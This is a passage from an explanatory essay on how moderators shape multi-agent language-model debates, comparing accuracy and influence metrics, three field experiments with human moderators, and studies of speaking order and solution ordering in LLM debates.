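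| Moderator alone | Initial majority | Questions | Final answer right with A | Final answer right with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 16 | 17 |
| Wrong | Right | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **74** | **82** |

A majority vote before the debate would have got 65 questions right, and Moderator A would have got 75 right on its own. With A moderating, the debate got 74 right. When A was wrong and the majority right, the debate ended with a wrong answer in 8 of 10 cases. Accuracy rose only because A was right more often than the majority to begin with, so replacing the majority's answer with its own did more good than harm.

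The percentages here assume that whenever the moderator and the majority disagreed, the final answer was one of their two answers. A's answer won 80% of the disagreements whether A was right or wrong, so the debate apparently didn't help A tell these cases apart. B's answer won 85% of the disagreements where B was right and only 10% of those where it was wrong. As moderator, B gets more questions right than either the vote or B answering alone. The gap between B's two percentages is a better measure of its judgment than the total.

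A may not have caused all eight losses in the table. The debaters may have abandoned the right answer before A did anything, as they often do without a moderator. Running the same questions without a moderator would show how many correct majorities are lost anyway. If the moderator is also the judge, an additional vote just before the decision separates majorities that changed during the debate from those the judge overruled.

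Only 30 of the 100 questions involve a disagreement between a side that was right and a side that was wrong, so the useful sample is small. With 8 losses in 10 cases, the true loss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. An experiment therefore needs hundreds of questions, preferably ones hard enough to produce disagreement.

### Coverage and mis-aggregation

The table leaves out debaters in the minority, who may have supplied the right answer when a moderator overrules a wrong majority. Hu and colleagues count two things that bring them in. Coverage is the share of questions on which at least one debater proposes the correct answer before the debate stops. Mis-aggregation is a wrong final answer on a question where a debater had proposed the correct one. With both expressed as shares of all questions,

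$$\text{accuracy} = \text{coverage} - \text{mis-aggregation} + \text{right answers that no debater proposed}.$$

The last term is zero for a vote and for any judge that must choose among the debaters' answers. In other setups it is worth checking, because a right answer that no debater proposed probably came from the moderator. In Hu and colleagues' results, the untrained moderator's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, implies about 14 such answers, though some may come from differences in how answers were matched.

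Suppose that in the invented example a debater in the minority had the right answer on 20 of the 35 questions where the majority was wrong, and that these 20 include every such question that A or B got right. Coverage is then 85%. A vote mis-aggregates 20 questions, A mis-aggregates 11, and B mis-aggregates 3. A has nearly halved the vote's errors, but most of its errors are of a different kind. In all 20 of the vote's errors, a correct minority lost. In 8 of A's 11 errors, a correct majority lost, and in the other 3 a correct minority lost. A single mis-aggregation figure doesn't show this difference, so it should be split by whether the majority was right.

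Debaters can also achieve high coverage without knowing the answers. Two debaters who disagree on a yes-or-no question always cover the right answer, as do four debaters who each pick a different option on a four-option question. Hu and colleagues point out that coverage also depends on when the debate stops. A moderator that stops early gives the debaters less time to propose the right answer, which lowers coverage and may also lower mis-aggregation, even if the moderator is no better at choosing. Comparing moderators on the same complete transcripts avoids this problem but leaves out their effect on the discussion.

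### Influence and balance during the debate

All the measures based on right answers fail on questions of policy or taste. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for signs of an unhealthy debate in the transcript. The agents debated political and city-planning questions, giving a stance from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) in each round. A language model scored the reasoning in every message from 0 to 1.

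To measure influence, Pitre and colleagues count how often other agents move closer to an agent's previous stance, and weight each move by the quality of the reasoning behind it. Dividing by the total gives each agent $a$ a share $p_a$ of the influence. For $A$ agents, the asymmetry is

$$1 - \frac{-\sum_a p_a \log p_a}{\log A}.$$

The concentration score is 0 when all agents have equal influence and 1 when one agent has all of it. For three agents with shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, the score is 0.42.

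Balance concerns how disagreement shrinks. Let $C_{\text{total}}$ be the fall in the spread of stances (their standard deviation) over the whole debate, $C_{\max}$ the largest fall in a single round, $V$ the number of times the spread switches between falling and rising, and $T$ the number of rounds. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero,

$$\text{balance} = \left(1 - \frac{C_{\max}}{C_{\text{total}}}\right)\left(1 - \frac{V}{T-2}\right).$$

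If the spread falls by the same amount at each of the four steps in a five-round debate, balance is 0.75. If all the agents agree by the second round and stay in agreement, it is 0. A debate in which no agent changes its stance gets a perfect score, because the small constant leaves the fraction at zero. Balance therefore has to be read together with the study's measures of engagement, which rises when agents change their stance with good reasons, and responsiveness, which rises when they move towards the rest of the group.

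Pitre and colleagues tested the measures by deliberately creating the problems. When they prompted one GPT-4o agent to dominate, the score for evenly shared influence fell by 83%, while the other three scores fell by 26% to 34%. When they prompted the agents to converge too early, balance fell by 76%. People who compared pairs of transcripts preferred the debate with the higher combined score 70% to 75% of the time. A language-model judge matched people's preferences less often, 56% to 63% of the time.

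Pitre and colleagues then applied multiple-choice versions of the measures to 100 MMLU-Pro questions, using three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Qwen-2.5-14b and Gemini-1.5-pro. When the initial majority was wrong, debates with high scores reached the right answer 74% of the time and debates with low scores 40%. Part of this gap is built into the measures, because a group can hardly recover from a wrong majority unless some agents change their answers, and changing answers for good reasons raises engagement. The agents also had complementary roles, such as skeptic and verifier. They acknowledge that unequal influence can be desirable when one agent knows the answer.

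The influence score has the same weakness as raw agreement, because an agent that moves towards another's stance may have got there by its own reasoning. If several agents held that stance, they all get credit for the move. The scores also cover only the agents' stances. In this study, a moderator chose the final answer when the agents failed to agree, and it could ignore a perfectly balanced debate and decide as it liked without changing the balance or asymmetry scores.

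## How far human moderators move the groups they lead

Three field experiments randomly assigned moderators to groups of people and measured how much the outcomes depended on the moderator. The results differed widely, and much of the difference may be due to the moderators' very different powers. Leaders of public meetings in São Tomé and Príncipe seemed to have a very large influence. Graduate students who read out a few scripted statements in a Yale classroom had a clear influence, while facilitators in Tanzania had none that the researchers could detect.

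### Public meetings in São Tomé and Príncipe

In 2004, São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off the African coast, held a national forum on its economic priorities, including the use of oil revenue. Citizens met in 148 groups and discussed twelve policy questions. The 41 discussion leaders came from civil society and public office. The organisers assigned them to meetings at random, and most led several. In each meeting, the leader recorded one collective answer to each question.

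Humphreys and colleagues found that the leader's identity explained over a third of the variation in the groups' answers on many of the questions. That figure overstates the leaders' influence, because even if the 41 leaders had made no difference, their identity would have explained 40/147 of the variation on average, or about 27%, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. For a single question to be significant at the 5% level, the leader's identity would have to explain roughly 36%.

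Correcting for chance also lowers the variance formula's estimate of the leaders' power. An $R^2$ of one third falls to about 8%, and under the same assumptions as before, the share of disliked outcomes that leaders can overturn falls from 58% to 29%. For a question with an uncorrected $R^2$ of 45%, the corrected $R^2$ would be 24%, which would imply that leaders can overturn 49% of the outcomes they dislike.

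Even so, the leaders almost certainly influenced the answers. Humphreys and colleagues tested whether answers differed between leaders by more than chance would produce, after allowing for differences between locations. The differences were significant at the 10% level on nine of the twelve questions, and at the 5% level on seven. If leaders had no influence, an average of 1.2 and 0.6 questions would reach those levels. The twelve tests are not independent, because the same leaders and groups supplied all the answers, but chance is still unlikely to explain so many significant results.

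Every group had a leader, so the experiment can't show what the groups would have decided alone, or detect any influence that all 41 leaders shared. It is also hard to say which of the leaders' traits mattered. When Humphreys and colleagues averaged the answers for each leader, gender was strongly associated with the answers on two issues and age on two others, and these traits explained 10% to 20% of the variation. That is weak evidence for any particular trait, since they tested both traits on many questions, with only 30 to 40 leaders for each question.

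The leaders' own opinions are the obvious explanation, and they did correlate with the groups' answers. But Humphreys and colleagues had the opinions of only 19 leaders, and with each leader counted once, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.46 to be significant at the 5% level. They also recorded these opinions after the meetings, so the leaders may have adopted their groups' views. The researchers call this possibility convoluted but admit that "we are not yet able to discount it".

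### Persuaded, silenced or misreported

A leader's opinion could get into a group's recorded answer in three ways. The leader may persuade people, which changes what they believe. The other two ways don't change anyone's beliefs. People may keep quiet about views the leader doesn't share, or the leader may write down an answer the group didn't give.

To tell them apart, Humphreys and colleagues used surveys that asked people individually for their opinions before and after the forum. Opinions did not shift significantly in any particular direction, except that the average preferred tax rate fell from 16% to 11%, while the median stayed at 10%. This suggests that the leaders' influence worked mostly through what people said in the meetings or what the leaders wrote down.

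The surveys can't rule out persuasion, though. Leaders with opposite views could have pulled people in opposite directions, leaving the average almost unchanged. Humphreys and colleagues also note that an effect may have worn off soon after the meeting, or that people may have repeated their earlier answers to look consistent. They also couldn't always separate silence from misreporting, and silence can lead to persuasion. If one part of a group keeps quiet, the rest hear mostly arguments from the other side and may be convinced by them.

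They suggest that in a future experiment, one person should lead the discussion and another should record its result. The other two experiments separated these roles by asking the participants themselves for the result.

### Scripted opinions in a classroom

Spada and Vreeland ran their experiment in an introductory politics course at Yale in 2007. The 107 students chose between writing three short papers and writing one short and one long paper, and then between taking only a final exam and taking a midterm and a final. The majority's choice bound the whole class. The students didn't know they were in a study, though the university's ethics committee had approved it.

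After the confidential survey of their preferences, the students discussed each question for 15 minutes in 24 groups of four to six and voted on it by secret ballot immediately afterward. The moderators were twelve graduate students who had never taught or graded anyone in their groups. For each discussion, the moderator was randomly assigned to support one option, support the other or stay neutral.

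Moderators who supported an option read out a statement at the start, in the middle and at the end. Those supporting short papers, for example, began by saying that two three-page papers might take less time than one eight-page paper. Those supporting the long paper replied in effect that thinking of ideas is the hardest part, and that the short paper could serve as a draft of the long one. Apart from reading the script, they could only nod or shake their heads. In the published script for the first discussion, the neutral moderator has only an opening and a closing statement, so the supportive moderators also contributed more material.

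*Participatory Decision Making* (Spada and Vreeland, 2010), an early version of the study, counted how many students changed their position. When the moderator supported the student's existing view, 0 of 58 did. With a neutral moderator, 15 of 90 did (17%), and when the moderator supported a different view, 25 of 66 did (38%). These counts include each student twice, once for each discussion.

Spada and Vreeland concluded that moderators are considerably better at reinforcing opinions than at changing them. Their raw data don't support this very well, because the three groups contain different kinds of students. The first group has no students who started out indifferent, since they had no view for the moderator to support. The other two contain 17 such students, nearly all of whom picked a side by the end. Sorting all the students by their initial position makes the comparison clearer.

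| Student's initial position | Changed when the moderator agreed | Changed with a neutral moderator | Changed when the moderator supported something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| The more popular option | 0 of 53 | 1 of 69 | 10 of 49 |
| The less popular option | 0 of 5 | 6 of 13 | 7 of 8 |
| Indifferent | none | 8 of 8 | 8 of 9 |
| **All** | **0 of 58** | **15 of 90** | **25 of 66** |

The best evidence of influence is in the first row. Students who held the popular view almost never gave it up with a neutral moderator, but 20% did when the moderator argued against it. They did so even though most of their classmates still agreed with them. (Two of the ten moved only as far as indifference.)

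The evidence that a moderator's agreement helps students keep their view is much weaker. Agreement could make little difference among students with the popular view, because only one in 69 would have changed their mind without it. It may have helped students keep the less popular view, which nearly half abandoned under neutral moderators, but one of the two groups in that comparison had only five students. If agreement had no effect, a result this extreme would still occur about 9% of the time.

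The final ballots provide an estimate of the moderators' power that doesn't depend on how changes of mind are counted. In the first discussion, the long paper won 3% of the vote in groups whose moderator opposed it, 17% in groups with a neutral moderator and 37.5% in groups whose moderator supported it. In the second, the corresponding figures for the midterm plus final were 74%, 94% and 97%. The gap between groups with opposing and supporting moderators was therefore 35 percentage points in the first discussion and 23 in the second. In the terms of the earlier model, this means moderators could overturn roughly a quarter to a third of the individual votes they were told to oppose.

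### Is the classroom result robust?

The moderator spoke to a whole group at once, so the experiment has 24 groups to compare rather than 107 independent students. The early version's comparisons of percentages treat every student in every discussion as independent, but its regression models allow for correlation within groups. In those models, the moderator's influence is significant at the 5% level only when the moderator supported the unpopular option, where the estimates are about twice their standard errors.

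In the 2013 version, Spada and Vreeland dropped this correction. They argue that it is unnecessary because students were assigned to groups at random, but this is a mistake. Random assignment ensures that the members of a group don't resemble each other before the discussion, but they then hear the same arguments, and one persuasive student can move several others. Votes would therefore tend to cluster by group even if moderators had no influence.

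Correcting for clustering matters for some of the published results. Without adjustment for initial preferences, the estimated effect of supporting the long paper is about 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 41. Any allowance for clustering would make that interval include zero. But when Spada and Vreeland adjust for initial preferences, the estimate is 23 points, which is 3.4 times its standard error. For groups of this size, the correlation within groups would have to be above roughly 0.4 to make that result statistically insignificant. The same is true of the effect of supporting the unpopular exam option.

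The experiment's largest estimate of the moderator's effect deserves less confidence. Adding controls for the students' characteristics, class section and the number of group members in favour of the long paper raises the estimate from 23 to 57 points. An estimate that changes this much with the choice of controls, in a sample of 107, is a poor guide to the effect's true size. The finding that moderators can move people away from a popular option looks solid, but the experiment provides little evidence about how well they can move people towards one.

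Spada and Vreeland also asked whether the moderator influenced the group more than one extra participant would. The early version estimates that, in the writing discussion, a moderator who supported the long paper moved students towards it more than support from up to half of the other group members did, but less than support from a larger share did. The margins of error overlap throughout, and the students' opinions weren't randomly assigned. A proper test would give the same script to an undercover participant in some groups and to the moderator in others. Spada and Vreeland considered this but didn't have undergraduates they could rely on to keep the secret.

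The moderators' skill may have mattered too. In the early version, moderators who rated their own ability as high changed the minds of 18 of 37 students who didn't already agree with them, compared with 7 of 29 for those who rated it as moderate. The 2013 version reports no differences between individual moderators, probably because they all read from the same script. Some moderators said they felt "paralyzed" by it and doubted they could have had much influence.

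A second random draw decided whether a group had to follow strict rules that limited speaking time and barred anyone from speaking twice before everyone had spoken once. In the first discussion, these rules raised the vote for the less popular option by about 17 points, whichever option the moderator supported. In the second, they had no significant effect. A moderator who says nothing about the question may therefore still affect the result by controlling who speaks and for how long.

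### Deliberative Polling in Tanzania

The third experiment was designed to prevent the kind of influence reported from São Tomé. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020) studied what Tanzanians wanted to do with the revenue from a large natural gas discovery. They used Deliberative Polling, a format with fixed rules that James Fishkin, one of the project's researchers, developed and trademarked.

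1. A random sample of the population answers a confidential questionnaire.
2. The participants receive balanced information on the options. In Tanzania, this was a video of about 30 minutes, based on a script approved by researchers, industry, civil society and politicians from all three major parties.
3. They discuss the options in small groups with a facilitator, and the groups put questions to experts who disagree with each other.
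4. The groups don't vote or try to reach a consensus.
5. Everyone answers the questionnaire again in private.

In April 2015, 370 people from across Tanzania came to Dar es Salaam for two days of discussion. The organisers divided them at random into 25 groups of about 15, and reshuffled the groups halfway through the four sessions. Facilitators were also assigned to groups at random and told to remain mostly passive, encourage people to speak and never express an opinion. The follow-up interviews took place by phone some weeks later.

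The event changed opinions. Compared with people who received no treatment, participants became more supportive of exporting the gas, by 0.27 standard deviations, and less supportive of paying out the revenue in cash, by 0.29. Their views on whether to save or spend the money did not change. A separate group that only watched the video showed no significant change on any policy question. People were therefore changing their minds in the discussions that facilitators led, but these results don't show whether they moved toward their facilitator's views.

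Sandefur and colleagues found no sign that facilitators moved participants toward their own views. They compared participants' later views with their facilitator's views before the event, controlling for participants' own earlier views. If a facilitator was one standard deviation more in favour of a policy, participants ended up 0.023 standard deviations more in favour. The standard error is 0.026, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.07. Even the upper end of that interval is only a quarter of the effect of the whole event.

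On a yes-or-no question, 0.07 standard deviations is about three percentage points for someone near the middle. That is a small effect on an individual, but a group vote would magnify it. If all 15 members of an evenly divided group became three points more likely to vote for an option, and they voted independently, the option's chance of winning a majority would rise by about nine points. The Tanzanian result rules out a strong influence on individuals, but not a modest influence on close group decisions.

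### How good is the Tanzanian null result?

The estimate is precise, but it may be too low. In the full survey of about 1,900 people, answers before the event barely predicted answers afterwards. On the four topics the groups discussed, people who started one standard deviation higher ended up between 0.01 lower and 0.19 higher. Either opinions about gas policy were very unstable, or the questions measured them poorly, perhaps because the first interview was in person and the second by phone. If the facilitators' recorded views were equally unreliable, the comparison would miss most of any influence they had. The problem would be smaller if facilitators had firmer opinions than the public, as they may well have.

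The test is also narrower than the one in São Tomé. It can detect a facilitator's influence only if that influence follows the facilitator's recorded opinion, whereas the differences between leaders in São Tomé reflect everything about them, including skill, age and authority. Sandefur and colleagues couldn't compare facilitators as the São Tomé study did because each one led only one session on each topic.

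They did check whether later opinions differed between groups, which would capture the combined influence of facilitators and participants, and found no significant differences. With 25 groups of about 15 people, such a test on a single topic would usually detect group differences that accounted for 7% or more of the variation in individual answers.

They also report no influence from the other participants, but this result is much weaker. The standard errors for the average view of the rest of the group are around 0.2, about eight times as large as for the facilitator. Random groups of 15 people have similar average opinions, so there was little variation from which to estimate an effect. The figures are compatible with participants strongly influencing each other, having no influence, or even moving away from the group's view.

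Sandefur and colleagues also looked for silence and misreporting, the two other mechanisms from São Tomé. An independent note-taker sat in on each session, and both the note-taker and the facilitator answered some of the poll questions on the group's behalf. Both sets of answers closely matched the participants' own later answers, and neither leaned towards the facilitator's view.

One set of reports showed a significant relationship in the opposite direction. The more a facilitator favoured a policy, the less support for it the report attributed to the group. The paper's text describes this as no relationship, and is inconsistent with its table about whether these reports came from the facilitators or the note-takers. If they came from the facilitators, some may have overcorrected in trying to be fair.

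### Why the results differ

The three experiments differ in almost every feature that could affect a moderator's influence.

| | São Tomé and Príncipe | Yale classroom | Tanzania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who moderated | Civil-society leaders and officials | Graduate students | Trained facilitators |
| Moderator's opinion | Their own, not controlled by the researchers | Assigned at random and read aloud | Their own, to be kept private |
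| What the group had to produce | One collective answer | Nothing, but each member voted | Nothing |
| How the researchers learned the outcome | From the leader's record | Secret ballot right after the discussion | Private interview weeks later |
| Influence found | Differences between leaders on most questions | 23 to 35 points between opposed moderators | 0.02 standard deviations, not significant |

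Students in the classroom experiment voted in secret and their groups didn't have to agree on anything, yet they still followed the moderator to some extent. Private answers alone are therefore not enough to protect people from the influence of a moderator who states an opinion. In Tanzania, facilitators were not supposed to state one, so participants should have had no facilitator's opinion to follow.

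In an experiment that fits this account, Cynthia Farrar and colleagues (2009) compared active and passive moderators, none of whom expressed a view, and found no robust difference in the participants' policy opinions. Spada and Vreeland, who summarise this experiment, also mention one by John Fulwider (2005), in which groups with a moderator changed their opinions more often than groups without one. A moderator may make people more willing to reconsider without pushing them in any particular direction, which would be consistent with the Tanzanian results.

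The moderator's standing is another possible explanation. In a laboratory experiment by Park (2012), moderators who appeared more expert had more influence. The leaders in São Tomé included public officials, whose opinions may have influenced participants more than a graduate student's would. In extreme cases, moderators have power over participants outside the meeting. Spada attended meetings on the city budget in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where moderators interrupted and shouted at participants, and warned that critics of the city government would get no money for their projects.

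Requiring a group to give a single answer could also make a leader's moderate influence look large. Suppose a leader raises each person's chance of supporting an option from 50% to 65%. If five people vote independently, the option's chance of winning a majority rises from 50% to 76%. The São Tomé experiment measured group answers, while the other two measured individual ones, so their effects would differ in size even if the leaders influenced each person equally.

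The data don't show how much each of these differences contributed. The Tanzanian study changed the facilitators' instructions, the need for agreement, the way of recording opinions and the quality of the information all at once. Its participants also heard from competing experts, which may have made the facilitator's view less important. The follow-up interviews took place weeks after the discussion, so any short-lived influence would have had time to fade, whereas the Yale students voted within minutes. A factorial experiment could settle the matter by varying these features separately, but none of the three studies used that design.

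All three experiments would also miss any effect that moderators have in common, because they compare moderators with each other or with a neutral one. Spada and Vreeland describe a possible example. In laboratory studies without moderators, discussion tends to push groups towards more extreme opinions, but in Deliberative Polls it doesn't. They suggest that professional moderators, who are often trained in conflict resolution, may prefer agreement and unintentionally steer people towards it.

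### From people to language models

None of the policy questions had an answer key, so the experiments measure influence, not accuracy. A leader in São Tomé who understood public finance may have improved a group's answer by overriding it. The students may likewise have changed their minds because the moderator made a good point about the workload. The closest thing to an accuracy measure is a short quiz about the gas discovery in Tanzania. Participants' scores rose by 0.33 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for people who only saw the video, but the tests of facilitator influence don't cover the quiz.

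The power to record the result carries over most directly to language models, since it doesn't depend on human psychology. A moderator model that names the final answer can replace the debaters' view with its own without persuading any of them, just as a leader could in São Tomé. Telling it to keep its opinion to itself during the debate, as in Tanzania, would not prevent this. But the Tanzanian checks are easy to copy. An experimenter can take a vote just before the moderator decides, and can also have another model infer the group's view from the transcript and compare it with the decision.

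The size of the persuasive effect is much less likely to carry over. Yale students cared about their workload and had firm preferences before they heard the moderator. Language models have no such stake in the answer, and they often change it for reasons that have little to do with the argument. On the other hand, they don't fear losing a grade or public funding. The timing does carry over. A debate's answer is usually taken immediately, as in the classroom, so even an influence that would fade within a week is strong enough to decide it.

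With models, an experimenter can also run the comparison that Spada and Vreeland could not, by inserting the same message into a debate under the name of either the moderator or an ordinary debater. If the debaters follow it more often when it comes from the moderator, the role has influence whatever the quality of the argument.

Some of Spada and Vreeland's proposed safeguards suit language models better than others. They recommend that organisers warn participants about the moderator's possible influence, ask moderators for their preferences beforehand, and pair moderators with opposing views when the stakes are high. All three are simple to try with models, though tests would be needed to show whether a warning makes a debater more critical or just more stubborn. They also recommend choosing moderators at random, partly because the biases of different people may cancel out. Random selection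 would achieve little with copies of the same model, which are likely to share most of their biases.

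## Choosing who speaks and in what order

The speaking rules in the Yale experiment affected one of the two votes, although they had nothing to do with the question under discussion. Control over speaking works more directly with language models, because a debater answers from the text in its context: the question, its own earlier messages and whatever it has read from the others. A moderator that sets the turns controls that text. It can let one debater write first, so that the rest answer after reading its argument. It can also decide whose message a debater reads last, or leave a debater out of the round. The moderator's opinion would not appear in the transcript, which would contain only the debaters' arguments.

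### An instructor compared with self-organised groups

Wang and colleagues tested their instructor agent on two tasks, with GPT-4o in every role. In the first, five agents predicted whether a hospital patient went home, went home with nursing or other support, moved to a longer-term care facility, or died. Each agent held one part of the patient's record. An agent with only the summary of the stay got 60.8% right on its own, while agents with only the operations, test results, medications or social history got between 33.7% and 41.2%. A vote among all five got 47.2%.

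In the second task, the agents checked a factual claim, each using one sentence of evidence that was usually irrelevant. One claim was that the fifth season of the television series *Ray Donovan* was its last. Only one of the six sentences refuted it, by reporting that the series ended after seven seasons. Working alone, agents were right 88.7% of the time with a relevant sentence and 19.2% with an irrelevant one.

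The agents wrote either all at once or in turn, in a set or random order. When they wrote in turn, each agent could read what the others had already written in that round. Self-organised groups carried over the full log of the last round, either alone or with a summary that each agent wrote for itself.

| Who organised the discussion | How the agents spoke | Discharge: accuracy | Discharge: input tokens | Fact-checking: accuracy | Fact-checking: input tokens |
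|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor | Set order | 58.8% | 4,867 | 85.4% | 2,859 |
| Instructor | Simultaneously | 46.2% | 13,119 | 86.9% | 2,111 |
| The group, with full log | Set order | 57.8% | 6,470 | 70.4% | 13,361 |
| The group, with full log | Random order | 45.2% | 9,531 | 68.8% | 15,368 |
| The group, with full log | Simultaneously | 50.7% | 25,663 | 49.3% | 28,099 |
| The group, with own summaries | Set order | 59.8% | 15,057 | 84.4% | 14,600 |
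| The group, with own summaries | Random order | 46.7% | 19,673 | 77.9% | 13,125 |
| The group, with own summaries | Simultaneously | 46.2% | 52,400 | 81.4% | 20,074 |
| The group, with own summaries | Each agent chose when to speak and to whom | 50.8% | 348,035 | 86.4% | 30,085 |

On the discharge task, order mattered much more than the instructor. All three groups with a set order scored between 57.8% and 59.8%, and no other group scored above 50.8%. Nearly all the percentages match whole numbers of patients out of 199, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the instructor's results are indistinguishable from those of the self-organised groups with a set order.

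Agents who took turns in a random order did no better than agents who all wrote at once, so the particular order must have helped. If it followed the order in which the paper lists the parts of the record, the agent with the summary of the stay spoke first, and the others had seen the best evidence before they answered. In a random order, that agent speaks first in only one discussion in five. The researchers fixed the order for the self-organised groups, while the instructor chose its own, so the instructor seems to have found an order about as good as theirs.

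The instructor's clear benefit was lower token use. Its ordered discussions used 25% fewer input tokens than one of the two self-organised groups with a set order, and 68% fewer than the other. But the agent with the summary of the stay used only 541 input tokens on its own, a ninth of the instructor's total, and none of the groups was more accurate than that agent.

The fact-checking results are consistent on token use but not on order. Groups with an instructor used between 2,111 and 2,859 input tokens, compared with at least 13,125 for groups without one. A set order beat a random one by only 1.6 points with the full log and 6.5 points with summaries. With an instructor, simultaneous talk did slightly better than a set order, by about three claims. In the self-organised groups, the agents' own summaries made a much larger difference than the order did. Here too, a single agent given all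 the evidence did better than any group, getting 90.5% right with 283 input tokens.

The experiment can't show how much the instructor's control over turns contributed, because the instructor also summarised the discussion, ended it and chose the answer. The number of rounds gives some indication, however. In the simultaneous format, agents don't read each other's messages within a round, and the instructor ended fact-checking discussions after an average of 1.16 rounds, so in most cases it chose from answers the agents had written independently. Its 86.9% must come mainly from picking the right answer or the right agents to ask, and hardly at all from the order of speaking. On the discharge task, the ordered discussions lasted 1.03 rounds on average, so the instructor's summaries had little chance to influence the agents.

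### Leaving the turns to the debaters

Debaters might be able to choose the speakers themselves if those with the best answers asked to speak most often. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), agents working on a logic task bid for the next turn on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 and 2 meant passing. Agents with a high-quality answer that the majority didn't share bid 2.23 on average, and the other agents bid 1.85. The difference is real but small, and even the agents with something to add usually passed. A moderator could do better if it can recognise which agents have something to add.

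Few experiments let a moderator choose the next speaker during the debate. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes MALLM, a software framework for debates whose built-in formats all fix the speaking order in advance. The paper mentions a moderator only as a possible addition. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) uses a separate agent to decide, for every pair of debaters, whether one reads the other's message in the next round. The agent bases these decisions on estimates of each debater's uncertainty and tendency to consult others, so it can block a message without taking a position on the question being debated.

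### Why the last solution in a list has more influence

The order in which debaters read each other's finished answers can matter even when they don't take turns speaking. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran debates among ten copies of a model and changed only the order of the others' solutions in each copy's prompt.

The researchers used the answer key to put the correct solutions at the end, an arrangement they call "Truth Last". They compared it with ordinary debate on nine models, after one round of revision.

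| Model and task | Ordinary debate | Correct solutions last |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, logical deduction | 41.2% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, logical deduction | 70.4% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, logical deduction | 87.2% | 90.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, geometric shapes | 65.2% | 89.6% |
| qwen-plus, geometric shapes | 65.2% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | 69.6% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, MATH500 | 76.4% | 76.4% |

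Small models gained the most, and not only because stronger models sometimes had little room to improve. On geometric shapes, qwen-plus and the small DeepSeek model both started at 65.2%, but qwen-plus gained 4.4 points while the DeepSeek model gained 24.4. Models from late 2026 may well be even less sensitive.

### A score that stands in for the truth

A moderator without the answer key needs some other way to decide which solution should come last. Zhang and colleagues use a consistency score. If $V_i$ is debater $i$'s current answer, its score is

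$$C_i = \sum_{k \ne i} \Pr(V_i = V_k).$$

Each debater gives one answer per round, so in practice the score is the number of other debaters who gave the same answer. If five of ten debaters answer A, three answer B and two answer C, their solutions score 4, 2 and 1 respectively. After every round, the method lists the solutions from lowest score to highest, so the C solutions come first and the A solutions last.

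The worked example is a question about handshakes between three teams of four players, where opponents shake hands three times and teammates once. The correct answer is 162 (144 between teams and 18 within them). One debater had answered 306. It then read six solutions, whose answers were 324, 306, 306, 162, 162 and 162 in that order, and switched to 162. This was lucky, because 306 and 162 had three supporters each, counting the debater's own answer, and the method could just as easily have put 306 last.

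Ordering solutions by consistency raised accuracy by up to 9.6 points over ordinary debate, but most gains were below 4. The three largest gains came where ordinary debate had done worse than a vote on independent answers. With the small DeepSeek model on logical deduction, for example, a vote scored 86.8%, ordinary debate 76.0%, and debate in order of consistency 85.2%. The new order mostly recovered accuracy that debate had lost, as Choi and colleagues' rule of copying the majority did. But when the majority is wrong, this order puts its answer in the most influential position, which makes it harder for a correct minority to change the result.

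### When debaters speak one after another

In debates where agents take turns, the first speaker seems to have an advantage. *When Order Matters* had two copies of a weaker model debate one stronger model for four rounds, followed by a majority vote. It tested ten pairs of models, such as GPT-4o-mini with Gemini 3 Flash, on about 800 multiple-choice questions. On questions where the two sides initially disagreed and one of their answers won, the stronger model's answer won 79.8% of the time when it spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. The debate's accuracy was 68.8% when the stronger model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last.

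This doesn't contradict the results of Zhang and colleagues. In their debates, all the solutions exist before anyone puts them in order, so the order affects only how much weight each one gets. When agents take turns, the order also affects what they write, because only the first speaker's opening message is independent. If the two weaker copies speak first, the second reads the first's answer before writing its own, and the stronger model may see two matching wrong answers before it writes anything. To favor a view, a moderator would therefore have a supporter speak first in a turn-based debate, but would put the same supporter's solution last in a finished list.

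Other experiments find an advantage in speaking first, though it doesn't always last. In one-on-one debates in *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026), the agent that spoke first won between 58% and 69% of the time, depending on the model and the side it argued. *NomicLaw* (2025), in which models propose laws, found that the first proposal won in 25% of runs when all the agents used the same model, but in only 12% when the models differed. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders for a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent. Attitudes leaned towards the first speaker's side early in the debate, but by the closing remarks they tended to be the same regardless of who had started.

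In *When Order Matters*, changing the speaking order moved the stronger model's influence by 21 points but accuracy by only 2.3. Control over turns therefore affects whose answer wins much more than whether that answer is right. One reason is that the weaker models are sometimes correct. Even with the stronger model last, the debate did better than that model alone, which got 62.3%.

When the stronger model spoke last, prompting it to be less agreeable raised its influence to 68.4% and accuracy to 68.1%, almost as high as when it spoke first. Making the weaker models more agreeable as well raised the stronger model's influence to 71.4%, but accuracy fell to 67.2%. A moderator that arranges the whole debate around the strongest model may lose what the others could have contributed.

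### When the moderator favours a wrong answer

If an answer's position in the debate has an effect whether or not the answer is correct, a moderator that puts its preferred answer last can do as much harm as good. Zhang and colleagues tested for this effect with three logical-deduction questions. For each, they collected 40 correct and 40 wrong solutions from Qwen2.5-7B, had the model debate after reading them in various orders, and measured how often it reached the correct answer in 50 runs.

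| Solutions, in the order the debaters read them | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 wrong, then 40 right | 94% | 100% | 78% |
| 40 right, then 40 wrong | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| 40 right, then 10 wrong | 50% | 52% | 20% |
| Right, wrong, right, wrong | 4% | 60% | 20% |

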